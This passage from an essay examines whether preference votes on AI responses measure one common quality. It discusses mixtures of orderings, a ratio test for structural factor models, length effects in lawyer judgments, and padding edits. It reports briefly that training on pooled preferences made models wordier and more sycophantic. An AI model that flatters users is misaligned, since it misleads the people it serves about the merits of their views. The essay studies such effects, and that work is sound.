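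*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in an experiment with real users. It brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. They clearly preferred a model trained further on their own earlier choices to a standard Llama model with only its developer's general preference training, but they preferred it only marginally to a model trained further on everyone's choices together. Their tastes may have changed in two years. As Kirk and colleagues note, a pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, because different people ask different questions.

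The participants' shared preferences were not always good. Training on them made the models wordier and more sycophantic, so the few participants who disliked flattery may have been the better judges on some comparisons.

The choice of data affects such tests considerably. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025), which also used PRISM, kept only prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation and response pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. Personal terms should help more on this filtered data than on unfiltered data, so the gains on the two are not comparable.

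Chawla and colleagues found more support for several orderings, mostly with language models as the raters. They asked seven models to make repeated choices about jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Some choices were circular. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, a mixture of orderings did at least as well as a single ordering with coin-toss noise. The largest gains were on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

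The mixture produced three orderings when applied to people's choices in the car dilemmas. The most common, with 59 per cent of the votes, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 per cent, had no clear interpretation.

### Disagreement where answers can be checked

Defenders of a single quality can reply that some disagreement is error. In the face-age comparisons, anyone who picked the younger person as the older one was wrong, even if they did so consistently. The half-life result also supports this reply, because several orderings often predicted the models' choices better than one did, even though each isotope has only one half-life.

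Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about its rank when ordering 50 cities by population. It placed Denver near the bottom in its main ordering and third in two others, which together accounted for 41 per cent of its choices. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The model made two incompatible errors about Denver's size and was not using a different definition of population.

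A second ordering is therefore poor evidence of a second legitimate preference. The argument shows little more than that, because nobody can look up the right length for an answer or the right person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple orderings as confusion when the questions are about cities and as differing values when they are about moral dilemmas, but the fitted mixtures look alike in both cases. They can distinguish confusion from differing values only because they know which questions have correct answers.

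Forced choices also create disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates rater error from cases in which a rater finds more than one option acceptable but has to pick one. Some of the forty raters might be happy with either answer and choose the short one only because they can't select both.

Many comparisons of AI answers involve both mistakes and differences in what raters want. Suppose forty raters prefer a short, friendly medical answer that gives the wrong dose to a longer one. If they believe the dose is correct, they are mistaken, and a model should give their votes little weight as evidence about the dose. But they may be right that the longer answer is cold and hard to follow, and their votes are the only record of that.

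## Which tests could support a real common cause?

An analyst can seldom tell from votes alone whether raters are responding to one property, responding to several, or making the same mistake. The analyst can learn more by adding a variable from outside the votes, such as a deliberate change to the text, and checking how each rater's scores change with it.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, developed a formal version of this idea for questionnaires. They start from the linear one-factor model:

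$$X_i=\lambda_i\theta+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is a person's answer to question $i$ minus the average answer to that question, θ is the latent variable, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer rises when θ rises by 1.

This model can fit well just because it describes the correlations between answers. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call it *structural* only if the answers are related to everything else in the world through θ alone. Let $Z$ be any other variable, with values 0 and 1. If the model is structural, the average answers in the two groups differ only because the groups differ in θ:

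$$E(X_i\mid Z=1)-E(X_i\mid Z=0)=\lambda_i\big[E(\theta\mid Z=1)-E(\theta\mid Z=0)\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the same for every question, so dividing each shift by its loading must give the same number. An analyst can check this without observing θ. $Z$ can be a randomised treatment or a later outcome, and the condition holds even if a third factor influences both θ and $Z$.

### Life satisfaction and death

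The Satisfaction With Life Scale asks people how much they agree with five statements. A single factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers, so researchers usually add the answers up. In a study of 12,998 Americans, the most satisfied third were 26 per cent less likely to die within four years than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for health, income and many other variables. Some of the statements predicted death better than others.

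| Statement, paraphrased | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|
| My life is close to ideal | 0.75 |
| My living conditions are excellent | 0.79 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 |
| I have the important things I want | 0.85 |
| I would change almost nothing | 0.98 |

A relative risk of 1 means no association. A question with a low loading should have a weak association with everything, so the last figure alone is not strong evidence against the structural model. The test allows for this by dividing by the loadings, and it still rejected the model. Its statistic was 57.25, compared with an expected value of 4 under the model. If the model were true, a statistic at least this large would occur in about one in 90 billion samples.

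Estimating the loadings requires the errors in different answers to be unrelated. If they are related, the test can wrongly reject the structural model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore devised another version of the test that needs no loadings but requires at least three values of $Z$. They divided people into four groups by survival and earlier exercise, and the test rejected the structural model again.

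This is strong evidence that no single "life satisfaction" causes all five answers and accounts for their association with death. The gap between 0.98 and the other four figures is not trivial, although a sample of more than 12,000 might reveal even a trivial departure from a common-cause model. The total can still be a useful summary of how satisfied people are.

Rejection does not identify the right structure, which might have several latent variables or none. Passing once is also weak evidence. A variable unrelated to all the answers passes automatically, because every shift is zero. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would become more confident in a structural model only if it passed with many different treatments and outcomes.

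### Lengthening a response

The following adaptation to raters is an illustration, not a published method. Responses take the place of people, and raters take the place of questions. Suppose a developer lengthens some responses and compares their scores with those of the originals. One rater has a loading of 1 and another has 0.5, so when θ rises by 1, the first rater's scores rise by 1 point and the second's by half a point.

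| Shift in first rater's scores | Shift in second rater's scores | Implied changes in θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | Pass |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.2 | Reject |

In the second row, length must affect at least one rater in some way other than through θ. Perhaps the second rater likes long responses for their own sake.

Shifts in real data are noisy, so the test needs a fair amount of data. Suppose each rater scores both versions of 100 responses, and random error gives each rater's score changes a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the implied changes then has a standard error of 0.22, so the gap of 0.8 in the second row is easy to detect. If the shifts were 0.4 and 0.3, the gap would be only 0.2, and the developer would need about 500 responses to detect it. Uncertainty in the loadings would increase the standard error and the number of responses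 needed.

Passing the test would still not show that the common cause is quality. Suppose the added text is padding, but both raters overvalue length in proportion to their loadings. Their scores would rise by 0.4 and 0.2, so the test would pass. This is the same shared bias that θ absorbs without loss of fit.

The test can also detect a shared bias that takes another form. If both raters add 0.3 points to any long response, regardless of their loadings, the implied changes in θ differ (0.3 and 0.6). The test works only if the loadings were estimated from responses of similar length, because otherwise the bias will have affected the loadings too.

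Raters who all follow the same checklist would also pass. Adding a source or correcting an error would raise every rater's total in the usual ratio. A test that uses raters as the indicators therefore cannot distinguish one property from several that all raters combine in the same way.

A test that uses criteria as the indicators can support a real common cause. Suppose that correcting a false date raises a response's accuracy score by 1 point and, through a halo effect, its style score by 0.3, while polishing the prose raises style by 1 and accuracy by 0.3. The style shift is 0.3 times the accuracy shift for the first edit and 3.3 times for the second, so a single θ cannot account for both. The loading-free version of the test could detect this with two criteria and three versions of each response (the original and one with each edit).

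An ordinary factor analysis might not distinguish a common cause from conditions that cause each other. VanderWeele (2024), in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, gives the example of anxiety and depression. Each can cause the other, which over time can make two separate conditions look like one factor in data collected on a single occasion.

### Scores that are not linear

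The published test is for linear models, but most rater models are linear only in log-odds. The lenient and harsh raters from the pass/fail example have the same discrimination, yet the same improvement in a response raises their pass rates by different amounts. A linear test could therefore reject a real common cause, unless the loadings were estimated from responses of about the same quality.

The two shifts are equal in log-odds, so a better version of the test for ratings would compare shifts in log-odds with the raters' discriminations. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) uses a related logistic model for antidepressants that lets the drug's effect differ by symptom. For raters, the analyst would estimate a separate effect of length on each rater. In a Rasch model, where all discriminations are equal, these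 effects should be equal too.

The same test works for comparisons. Suppose two raters with discriminations of 1 and 0.5 choose between the long and short versions of each response, and lengthening helps every response equally. If they choose the long version 60 and 55 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4 and 0.2. These are in the same ratio as the discriminations, so the test passes. If the second rater instead chooses the long version 65 per cent of the time, the test fails because that rater's log-odds are about 0.6 rather than 0.2.

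Scores that bunch at the ends of a scale can also make one variable look like two. VanderWeele simulated six indicators of a single variable, three of which could not register low values and three of which could not register high ones. A factor analysis overwhelmingly rejected a one-factor model and accepted a two-factor model. Lenient raters who give most responses a 7 and severe raters who give most a 1 could produce the same spurious second factor.

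Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, recommend adding up many yes/no answers because the total has a more nearly linear relation to the latent variable. In their simulations, the relation became steadily more linear as the number of answers rose from 5 to 20. A developer could use a rater's total on a long checklist in the same way. Fu and Green also warn that a treatment can change how people understand the questions. A rater who sees a very long response may, for example, start to read "helpful" as "thorough".

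### Responses written to a set quality

Researchers can vary quality itself, instead of length, and check whether raters notice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or advising a client by email. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" responses, where the level applied to six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers then compared responses from different levels or scored them against a rubric.

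In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level response 66.9 per cent of the time. Rubric scores favoured the higher level only 54.2 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues pooled the comparisons for each task with a Bradley–Terry model, and the resulting order of the three levels had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Pooling can produce such a high correlation from modest individual accuracy because it averages out errors that raters do not share.

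The higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer response would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. Each pair kept its excellent response, but the shorter, lower-level response was replaced with a lower-level one that was longer than the excellent response by about the same amount. For example, if the excellent response had 1,000 words and the original lower-level response had 700, the replacement had about 1,300. The lawyers' preference for the excellent response fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

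Yang and colleagues divide the original preference into a part $L$ associated with length and a remainder $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L$$

This makes $L$ 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the 20.3-point advantage above chance (95 per cent interval roughly 44 to 94 per cent). This estimate comes from the 300 repeated pairs, all of which included an excellent response. If the same share applied to the full data, the lawyers would prefer the higher level about 56 per cent of the time when both responses were the same length.

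The calculation assumes that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. The second assumption is doubtful because a model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may include more useful analysis, and a lawyer who prefers the result may be right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not call the 66 per cent a bias. They could narrow down the explanation by adding a third version that reaches the same length through repetition.

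The quality levels are also uncertain, because "excellent" describes the instruction rather than a verified result. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good responses in 69 of 100 comparisons, but these checks also rely on raters. All six qualities rose and fell together, so the experiment cannot show whether the lawyers responded to one property or several. It gives only weak support to the claim that votes follow goodness, because the 95 per cent interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

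### Edits with a known effect

Padding avoids part of this problem. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of language models as raters, pads a response by repeating some of its sentences. This makes the response longer and strictly worse, so a rater who prefers the padded version is rewarding length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change a score with edits that should not, such as new line spacing or a paraphrase. Both kinds are necessary, because a rater who gave everything a 4 would look perfectly stable if tested only on the second kind.

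More natural edits are harder to trust. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had graduate students check 250 pairs, three students to a pair, to make sure that making a response wordier had not lowered its quality. The check is sensible, but students who like long responses could miss a loss of quality. Some of the paper's other edits leave the response untouched and only attach a note, for example to give it prestige, so the response cannot be the cause of any change in scores.

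*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts a language model to improve one attribute of a response and preserve the rest. If the model succeeds, separate edits for accuracy, tone and completeness would be ideal for the ratio test. But the model may well add length or confidence along with accuracy, so a developer should measure what else changed.

### Standards outside the votes

Researchers can sometimes determine which response is better without asking for preferences. They can use known ages, as in the face comparisons, or correct answers to mathematics problems. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a single language model compared solutions to difficult problems several times, judging a different aspect each time. When only one of the two solutions was correct, it received most of the model's votes in 78 to 92 per cent of cases, depending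 on the problems and the models used.

The votes on each aspect also formed a consistent order in 89 to 98 per cent of sets of three solutions, compared with the 75 per cent expected from coin tosses. Together, these results are good evidence that the votes follow correctness and that one ordering describes most of the votes on each aspect. They do not extend to other qualities, such as how clearly a solution is explained. Developers also have the least need for preference labels on tasks with answer keys.

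When there is no answer key, experts can check responses for specific errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the medical summaries that Google's AI places above its search results. In a general check, 93.4 per cent contained no false information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2 per cent of the summaries made at least one of them. A rater who looks only for obvious mistakes could therefore give high scores to many summaries with harmful errors. The specific check is the better standard, but it covers only the errors physicians anticipated.

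Later outcomes are another possible standard. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) points out that researchers usually validate dialogue ratings against human judgement and rarely against outcomes such as purchases. But outcomes have many causes, and Yang and colleagues decided against using court results because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.

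An outcome that is a poor measure of quality can still serve as $Z$ in the ratio test. Suppose several lawyers score the same briefs, and $Z$ is whether each brief won. Strong facts may help a brief both win and read well. If a single θ explains all the scores, the difference in each lawyer's average score between winning and losing briefs should still be proportional to that lawyer's loading. The test can detect when strong facts raise one lawyer's scores more than that lawyer's loading predicts.

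### The data these tests need

| Test | Claim it bears on | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio test across raters | One dimension and common cause | Rater identities, and at least three raters who score the same responses, or two raters and three versions |
| Ratio test across criteria | Common cause behind all criteria | Separate scores on at least three criteria, or two criteria and three versions |
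| Responses written to set levels | Goodness | Levels with independent support, and lengths balanced between levels |
| Padding | Goodness | Padded and original versions of the same responses |
| Correct answers, expert checks or later outcomes | Goodness, for the property checked | Ratings of the same responses that the standard covers |

None of these tests is needed for the summary claim, and a failed ratio test leaves it intact.

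Public preference datasets often lack the data that the ratio tests require. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each label, so nobody can estimate a rater's loading from it. JudgmentBench used identifiable raters, but each lawyer saw responses drawn from 50 versions at each level, so its comparisons include only three cases where lawyers judged the same pair. Many other datasets have only two responses to each prompt and no edited versions.

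Collecting suitable data need not be expensive. If three raters scored 500 responses and a longer version of each, they would produce 3,000 scores, about 7 per cent of the number of labels in MultiPref. Writing the longer versions would be difficult, because each must differ from its original only in length.
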